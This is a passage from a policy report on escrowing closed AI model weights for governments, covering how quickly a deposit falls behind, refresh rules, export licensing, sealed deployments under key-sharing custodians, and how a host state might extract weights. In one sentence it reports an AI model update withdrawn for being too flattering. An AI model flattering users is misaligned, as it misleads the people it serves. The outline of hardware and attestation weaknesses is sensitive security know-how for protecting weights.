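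| Any open-weight model, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | 5–7 months ahead | 2–4 months ahead | 2–4 months behind |

After a year the deposit is behind in every row. It may also be much less convenient to run than its free competitors. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within about a year. A deposit the size of Kimi K3 would still need a cluster.

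Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in what they can do. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American test of Kimi K3 on 41 real software flaws. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. If a state wants a model to find such flaws in its own systems, a deposit with a four-month lead could determine whether it has that ability.

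The lead matters especially for cyber defence because attackers can download open-weight models too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later, anyone could download a model that was also good at building complete attacks on its own. A state that opened a year-old deposit would probably have a weaker model than its attackers.

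### The gap to the newest models

A deposit falls behind the newest closed models from the day of the next release. The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that it doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly in software. At that rate, after t months the frontier's horizon is

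2^(t/3.6)

times the deposit's. That is 1.8 times after three months, 3.2 times after six and about ten times after a year. A deposit that could do 27-hour tasks when sealed would be competing a year later with models that could do 270-hour tasks.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable on METR's benchmark. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is less certain that the benchmark reflects ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times too high for the two companies' real tasks, at an 80% success rate.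 Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. A deposit used for messy office work may therefore fall behind more slowly than the formula suggests.

Other evidence suggests that a deposit could fall behind faster. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside, and its main estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If closed developers speed up and open-weight developers do not, a deposit will fall behind the frontier sooner but keep its lead over free models for longer.

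### Why an old model can still be useful

A state whose services already run on a model has reason to want that exact model, even when a free one scores higher. Its staff have written prompts and tools for it, and its hospitals or courts may have spent months checking the model's answers. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. For continuity, what matters is how hard it would be to move every service to another model in a hurry, and the existence of better models doesn't by itself make that easier.

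A state could avoid this problem by building its services on open-weight models from the start. AISI notes that they offer a dependable base that providers can't change or retire. But the state would then be using a weaker model in normal times and taking on political risks. Woodward and Rogoyski consider open-weight models both more capable and more politically exposed as a fallback than people assume. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and some governments will not use them for sensitive work. If such a government accepts only American models, its fallback is Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts 177 days behind the frontier. A deposit would then keep its lead for about twice as long as it would if the government accepted Chinese models.

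Open-weight models might also become illegal. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that some AI safety experts expect a ban, and argues that an American ban would cede open-weight models to China. A ban could stop new releases but could not recall copies already downloaded. A cautious state should therefore download the best open-weight models now, which would take little storage because Kimi K3's whole file is only about 1.6 terabytes. If bans in both the United States and China then stopped new releases, the deposit would keep whatever lead it had at that point.

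### Changes under the same name

A correct deposit can stop matching the public service even when the developer hasn't announced a new model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o inside ChatGPT without renaming it, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. A developer can also compress the weights further, rewrite the system prompt or, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, change the safeguards.

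An honest deposit might therefore fail a sensitive identity test, such as Miao and colleagues', a month after the sealing. To tell drift from fraud, the beneficiary should compare the deposit with answers it recorded around the date of sealing. The agreement should also require the developer to publish a dated root for every set of weights it serves and a salted hash for every system prompt. If the service changes and the log has a new entry for that day, the deposit is out of date, but a change with no entry would be a breach.

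The depositor can easily keep up with changes to small files, because a new prompt or classifier can be sealed without resealing terabytes of weights. Testers should still repeat part of the restore test.

Developers eventually withdraw old versions. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and OpenAI publishes a list of shutdown dates. The beneficiary has to finish recording its reference answers before the shutdown. In November 2025 Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, though the pledge doesn't give outsiders a right to use them. If the custodians lost their key, Anthropic could seal the same file again and testers could confirm it against the original root.

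### Choosing a refresh rule

The parties could replace the deposit at every release, at fixed intervals, or whenever measured capability has risen by a set amount. Suppose a new deposit takes d months to test and seal, and the parties refresh it every T months. Its age then runs from d to d + T, so the share of time for which it is ahead of the free models is

(L − d) / T,

up to a maximum of 100%. The table below uses a lag of four months and a delay of one. It also assumes that each refresh requires three weeks of testing, which allows for installation, the restore test, a search for backdoors and one repeat of any failed benchmark.

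| Refresh rule | Refreshes per year | Weeks of testing per year | Share of time ahead of free models | How a depositor could exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every release, at Anthropic's recent pace | 4 or 5 | 12 to 15 | 100% | Give the next model a new name, or keep it for internal use |
| Every 3 months | 4 | 12 | 100%, but only just | Launch a better model the day after a refresh |
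| Every 6 months | 2 | 6 | 50% | The same |
| Every 12 months | 1 | 3 | 25% | The same |
| Each doubling of METR's time horizon | 3 or 4 | 9 to 12 | 83% | Dispute the measurement or hide the model's full ability |

In cybersecurity, where the lag is six and a half months, refreshing the deposit every six months would keep it ahead 92% of the time, compared with less than half the time if it were refreshed annually.

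The chips are a small part of the cost. Renting two machines with eight B300 chips each for three weeks would cost about $54,000 at Spheron's price. People are scarcer than chips, because the witnessed sealing must also be repeated at every refresh, and an agreement covering four developers would need at least 12 weeks of testing per developer. Much of the preparation can be reused, including the secure room, the custodians' smart cards and, if the architecture stays the same, most of the software.

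A rule based on capability adapts if progress speeds up, but someone has to measure the capability. Outsiders can easily do this for public models, but they need the developer's cooperation for internal ones. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its assessment, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A state could not base a legal claim on evidence it was not allowed to see.

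The parties could avoid this difficulty by testing open-weight models instead, although no published scheme appears to do so. During the restore test, an independent examiner would record the deposit's scores on a set of secret questions. Whenever a strong open-weight model came out, the examiner would test it on the same questions, without needing anything from the depositor. A refresh would be due once an open-weight model scored within an agreed margin of the deposit. This rule tracks the deposit's lead directly, and the depositor can't influence the result. The margin has to be wide enough to leave time to seal the next deposit, and the parties should also set a maximum interval between refreshes in case open-weight releases stop.

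### Depositing only the differences

If a new model is a lightly retrained version of the old one, the depositor could in principle seal only the changes. Some retraining methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the change to each weight matrix as two thin matrices, whose product is added to the original. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, the two thin matrices together are about 0.4% of the original's size.

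Ordinary retraining makes small changes to almost all of a model's weights. Even if it changed only one weight in 100,000, a chunk of a million weights would contain ten changes on average, and only about 130 of 2.8 million chunks would be unchanged. The depositor could still compress a list of the changes. But a model trained from scratch shares nothing useful with its predecessor, so a list of its changes would be as large as the model.

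Storing only the differences between versions also saves little of the expense, because testers still have to run the complete new model. A chain of differences is more fragile too, because damage to one early deposit would make all the later ones unusable. Depositing a full copy each time is safer, but each copy needs a new encryption key, because AES-GCM combines the file with a stream of digits computed from the key and a starting number. If the depositor reused both, anyone holding the two ciphertexts could cancel out the stream and see how the versions differed.

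The custodians should keep the previous deposit at least until the new one has passed its tests. A beneficiary that values continuity would want them to keep the previous one for as long as its services use that version.

### When the next deposit does not come

A state can verify a deposit it already holds, but it must rely on the depositor's promise to make future ones. The depositor becomes more tempted to stop over time, because the state's alternatives get worse. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a state that gave up its own training programme would have to pay 8 to 43 times as much to resume frontier training after three years.

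The depositor's government can also forbid a refresh, just as the June 2026 directive showed it could forbid ordinary access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's new framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it ruled out sharing models with foreign governments. An American developer that signed an escrow agreement now could therefore be promising something illegal.

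Sending a deposit abroad may count as an export under US law even if it is encrypted. Since 2016, US regulations have generally not treated sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if it is encrypted from end to end and only the sender and recipient can decrypt it. Custodians who hold shares of the key can decrypt a deposit together, so it might not qualify. Before signing, a beneficiary should ask for a licence that covers the first shipment, future refreshes and the distribution of key shares. The US government could still revoke the licence, but the revocation would be public and dated.

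The agreement can then make a missed refresh a breach, which is unusually easy to prove because anyone can check whether a new root appeared in the public log by the deadline. The depositor could meet the deadline by sealing junk, so the refresh should count only once the deposit has passed its tests. Independent testers should decide whether it passes, because a beneficiary that wanted the model released early might reject a sound deposit. The agreement must also say that a government order does not excuse a missed refresh. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and a guarantee with an exception for export controls would fail in the case it was meant for.

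Releasing the last good deposit is an obvious penalty for missing a new one, but it has to happen quickly. Suppose Anthropic had deposited Fable 5 at launch, and the US government had then forbidden it to deposit Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. If the custodians had allowed four months for talks, they would have released Fable 5 around New Year, two months after Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it. If they had allowed one month, the beneficiary would have had Fable 5 about a month before it was overtaken. Depositors will resist such short deadlines, since a delayed flight or a failed benchmark could lead to the release of a model.

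Money keeps its value for longer than deposited weights do. The depositor's government could place funds with a third party, which would pay the beneficiary for each month of delay. If the funds are meant to cover the cost of restarting a training programme, they have to grow with that cost, because a sum sufficient at signing would cover at most an eighth of it after three years.

The beneficiary can also limit its exposure by making its own concessions in stages. For example, it could agree not to train a rival model for six months at a time, and renew only after each new deposit had passed its tests. This works if the state keeps its engineers and chips together in the meantime, perhaps by using them to run the restore tests.

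## Would states be safer running the sealed model now than storing it?

If the depositor let a beneficiary run the sealed model, the beneficiary could immediately put to work the chips and engineers it keeps ready for a release. The encrypted weights would go to a data centre on the beneficiary's territory, where only protected hardware could decrypt them. Ministries could then use the model every day, although nobody in the data centre should be able to read or copy the weights.

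Using the model every day would show that the key works and that the software runs on the beneficiary's own chips, which storing the file does not. An audit of 459 random chunks would almost always miss a single spoiled one, but if that chunk ruined the model's answers, users would notice within minutes. They would not notice a backdoor until someone supplied the trigger, and they could not tell whether the developer's other customers were getting a better model.

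### How a sealed model starts

Many companies already want something similar, because they would rather not send confidential records to an AI developer's servers. Nvidia publishes a reference design in which the developer delivers an encrypted model to a customer's machines and never sees the questions or answers. Together with Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* and *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, it describes roughly this sequence:

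1. The customer's machine starts a closed software package built by the developer. Ordinary logins are disabled, so the customer's staff cannot look inside.
2. The processor and the AI chips send a key-release service a fresh attestation of the software and of the chips' built-in programs.
3. The service compares the attestation with a list of approved versions, and withholds the key if anything differs.
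4. If everything matches, the service releases the key, and the machine decrypts the weights into protected memory.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers the processor, the AI chips' memory and the links between chips, so a protected model can now run on more than one chip.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, published an open specification for the conditions of release, the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software, and both the developer and the custodian sign it. OPAQUE's platform chief, Imran Siddique, says it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

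Most of the evidence that it works comes from OPAQUE. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique describes a trial in which the service released a key to approved software and refused it to a modified version. But the trial used made-up attestations and a placeholder key, and it loaded no weights. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite has 91 cases, none of which checks a real AI chip's signature. Siddique also warns that approved software is not necessarily safe, since it could include a function for exporting weights. The manifest could be a convenient way to record what two states have agreed, but it is not evidence that the hardware would withstand an attack by either of them.

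### Sharing that nobody can take back

These commercial designs let the developer withdraw the model. Aarne and Petrie consider a scheme that would prevent withdrawal, as one way to stop a single state from getting too far ahead in AI. In their scheme, each AI chip has an additional processor that enforces agreed rules. A leading state could put its model on other states' chips with no way to take it back, and the recipients could use it in private but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards.

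They also consider having the chips enforce the sharing by blocking deployment of a new model until certain other states have received it. They think this would be hard to do without a trusted third party resembling an escrow provider, and expect states would more probably rely on ordinary diplomatic pressure, perhaps with the recipients paying a market price. They call all guarantees of this kind radical and speculative, and do not work out how the permanent sharing would operate.

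### Stored and running copies compared

| | Stored deposit | Running copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that it is usable | A restore test at each sealing, then nightly hashes | Daily work on the beneficiary's own chips |
| Risk of theft | A thief needs the ciphertext and enough key shares | The readable weights are in the machine's memory, and one compromised machine may be enough |
| Dependence on the depositor | None after sealing, until the next refresh | Renewals, restarts and software updates, unless custodians control them |
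| Cost of idle hardware | Chips held in reserve do nothing useful for the beneficiary | The chips earn their cost every day |
| Speed after a cut-off | Days or weeks, while custodians assemble the key and engineers install the model | Immediate, for as long as the machine has permission to run |

Idle chips are expensive to keep. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, and renting 64 B300s at Spheron's November price would cost about $3.8 million a year. A state could instead wait to rent chips until it needed them, but other states that had lost the same service might be looking for chips at the same time.

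The speed advantage would have mattered in June 2026, when a ministry with a local copy of Fable 5 could have redirected its requests within minutes. But it would have had only the computing capacity it was already running. A cluster that normally serves a few hundred analysts cannot serve every hospital, so the beneficiary should decide in advance which services come first.

### Does the key bring back the off switch?

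Running the model now may not be safer than storing it, because a running copy could still need the depositor's permission. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a machine has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop answering and erase its key. If Anthropic had controlled the renewals for a copy of Fable 5 in Europe, the June directive would presumably have forced the company to stop granting them.

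The copy would have kept running until its last authorisation expired. If each authorisation lasts c days and the machine renews it every r days, the copy can run for between c − r and c days after renewals stop. A European copy with 30-day authorisations renewed daily would have outlasted the nineteen-day shutdown, but one with one-hour authorisations would have stopped within an hour. A developer will prefer short authorisations so that it can quickly shut down a machine that someone has broken into. Even 30-day authorisations would not keep a copy running through a dispute that lasts a year.

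Sharing control of the key-release service is safer than letting the beneficiary run it alone, because the beneficiary could then send the key to an unprotected machine and read the weights. Suppose nine custodians hold shares of the key, and any six can start a machine. Once started, the model runs indefinitely unless six of them sign an order to stop it. If the depositor's government and the beneficiary are both custodians, each would need five others to agree before it could switch the model off or obtain the key.

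Requiring all nine signatures would be a mistake. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state that found a flaw in such devices might exploit it and refuse to sign the repair. They also warn that one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict another bloc's chips. The beneficiary's engineers therefore need to examine both the mechanism and the rules about who may use it.

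Shared keys would still leave other ways to stop the model:

- **Restarts.** A power cut erases the key from the machine's memory, so at least six custodians must be able to respond within hours. Otherwise, anyone who can cut the power can stop the model for days.
- **Updates.** According to Nvidia, changing a driver or the inference software changes the attestation, and the key stays locked until someone approves the new version. If only the depositor can approve it, the beneficiary may have to keep running software with known security holes. The custodians need the power to approve updates, and the source code to judge them.
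- **Chip certificates.** The key-release service checks whether the manufacturer has revoked a chip's certificate. The US government could order Nvidia to revoke those of every chip in the beneficiary's data centre. The custodians could agree to ignore later revocations, but some of those might be genuine warnings that a chip was compromised.

Chips with a single model's weights built permanently into the silicon would need no key. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes such chips from the company Taalas, which produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Nobody could revoke the model remotely, but each update would require new chips, and a state with a good laboratory could try to read the weights from the old ones.

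Whichever design the parties choose, the beneficiary should test the running copy by disconnecting it from the outside world. The test has to last longer than one authorisation period, because a machine authorised for 30 days at a time would pass a one-week test and still stop on day 31.

### Could the beneficiary extract the weights?

The developer's main objection is that a state would have the machine in its own building, with years to attack it. Protected hardware is weakest in this situation. Both *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, and Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* say that the hardware's protections don't cover physical attacks. That exclusion may be reasonable when the customer is a bank with a contract and a reputation to protect, but an intelligence agency has more skill and more to gain from an attack.

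A successful attack might also go unnoticed. Pogorelec explains that someone checking a valid signature cannot tell whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. A state that had extracted the signing key could imitate an approved machine on an ordinary computer and receive the decryption key.

Inspecting the hardware beforehand is not enough, because a thief may need only one compromised device. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices were compromised, this would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, but if only one were compromised, the chance of finding it would be 0.1%. They expect even a mature scheme to need some inspections after the chips are installed.

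Better hardware may eventually overcome the objection. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. It would have no operating system, and its circuits could do little except run the model. The weights would sit in write-once memory with no path to the outside, and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. The paper cites estimates that protection against state-level physical attacks would take 18 months to four years to develop, and says the complete module is probably several years from production. If the memory can hold only one model, every refresh would also require new modules.

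Until then, the parties would have to guard the machines. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of very strict security rules, requires weights to be kept in isolated enclaves, each within a single building. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and large transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. A machine room abroad could follow these particular rules, with staff from several custodian states guarding the doors. The guards could not stop the beneficiary's government from sending police in by force if it was willing to break the agreement openly, but they would probably give the developer some warning, and perhaps time to erase the keys.

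The developer could limit its losses from theft by letting only older models run abroad. Open-weight models currently match a closed model's general ability after about four months, so a state that stole six-month-old weights would gain little over a free download. The theft would still expose the model's architecture and let the thief remove the safeguards, and the model might still be slightly ahead in cybersecurity. But the developer would lose much less than if its newest model were stolen.

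A state running the sealed model could copy its abilities without extracting the weights. Gekker and colleagues note that someone can train an imitation on a model's answers even if the hardware is perfect, and they consider this an open problem. Ordinary customers can try this too, but a developer can watch its own service for suspicious patterns of requests, which it cannot do when a ministry uses the model in private. The sealed software could cap the number of answers per day, although a low cap would also limit legitimate work.

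The beneficiary also takes a risk, because its officials would be typing confidential material into a foreign developer's software. Nvidia's protections do not cover a malicious software package from the model's provider. But the beneficiary controls the network, so it can keep the machine offline except for the short messages needed to release keys, and send those over a very slow connection.

### Running one copy and storing another

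The two arrangements cover different emergencies. A running copy keeps essential services going during the first weeks of a cut-off, while the custodians decide whether to release the stored deposit. If the depositor stops the running copy, or the beneficiary needs to adapt the weights, the stored copy is the fallback. Because the sealed copy had been running, the chips would already be in place and the staff would know how to operate the model.

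The daily evidence applies to the stored copy only if the two are known to match. They could be made to match by having the machine load the escrowed file itself. Nobody appears to have built such a system, but it could work as follows:

1. At each restart, the machine takes the ciphertext from a custodian's store and checks it against the published ciphertext root.
2. Six custodians check the machine's attestation and send it their encrypted key shares.
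3. The protected software rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and hashes the weights.
4. The machine signs a report containing the resulting root, and the beneficiary compares it with the published plaintext root.

Decrypting and hashing a 2.8 TB model would take less than an hour at the speeds used earlier. A matching hash would show that the stored file, the six shares and the running weights belong together, and using a different six shares each time would eventually test all nine. Tinfoil, a company that runs models in protected hardware, already puts a root hash in the name of the folder its software loads a model from. As with any attestation, the beneficiary's programmers must first inspect the program that computes the root hash.

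Using one key for both copies adds little risk from an attack on the machine's memory, since an attacker who could read the key there could probably read the weights too. The greater risk is that custodians get used to sending their shares, and six of them send theirs to a machine with a forged attestation. Giving the running copy its own key would avoid this. Matching roots would still show that the running weights are the committed ones, but the beneficiary would have to rely on the sealing ceremony and rehearsals for evidence that the custodians' shares open the stored file.

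Comparing roots would miss some differences. The running copy may use weights compressed for particular chips, in which case the deposit should contain that version too. Its software also includes the attestation and licence checks, which the stored model must run without. Testers therefore still need to install the stand-alone package on an isolated machine at each refresh, though they can skip most of the quality tests if the weights are identical.

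The developer also has to update the running and stored copies together. If the developer updates the running model in March and the custodians do not receive the new deposit until June, three months of successful use are not evidence that the stored file works. The beneficiary should keep the old version running until the new deposit has passed its tests. If the developer allows only older models to run abroad, successful use of the running copy can be evidence that an earlier deposit works, and the custodians should keep that deposit. The newest deposit still needs its own full restore test.
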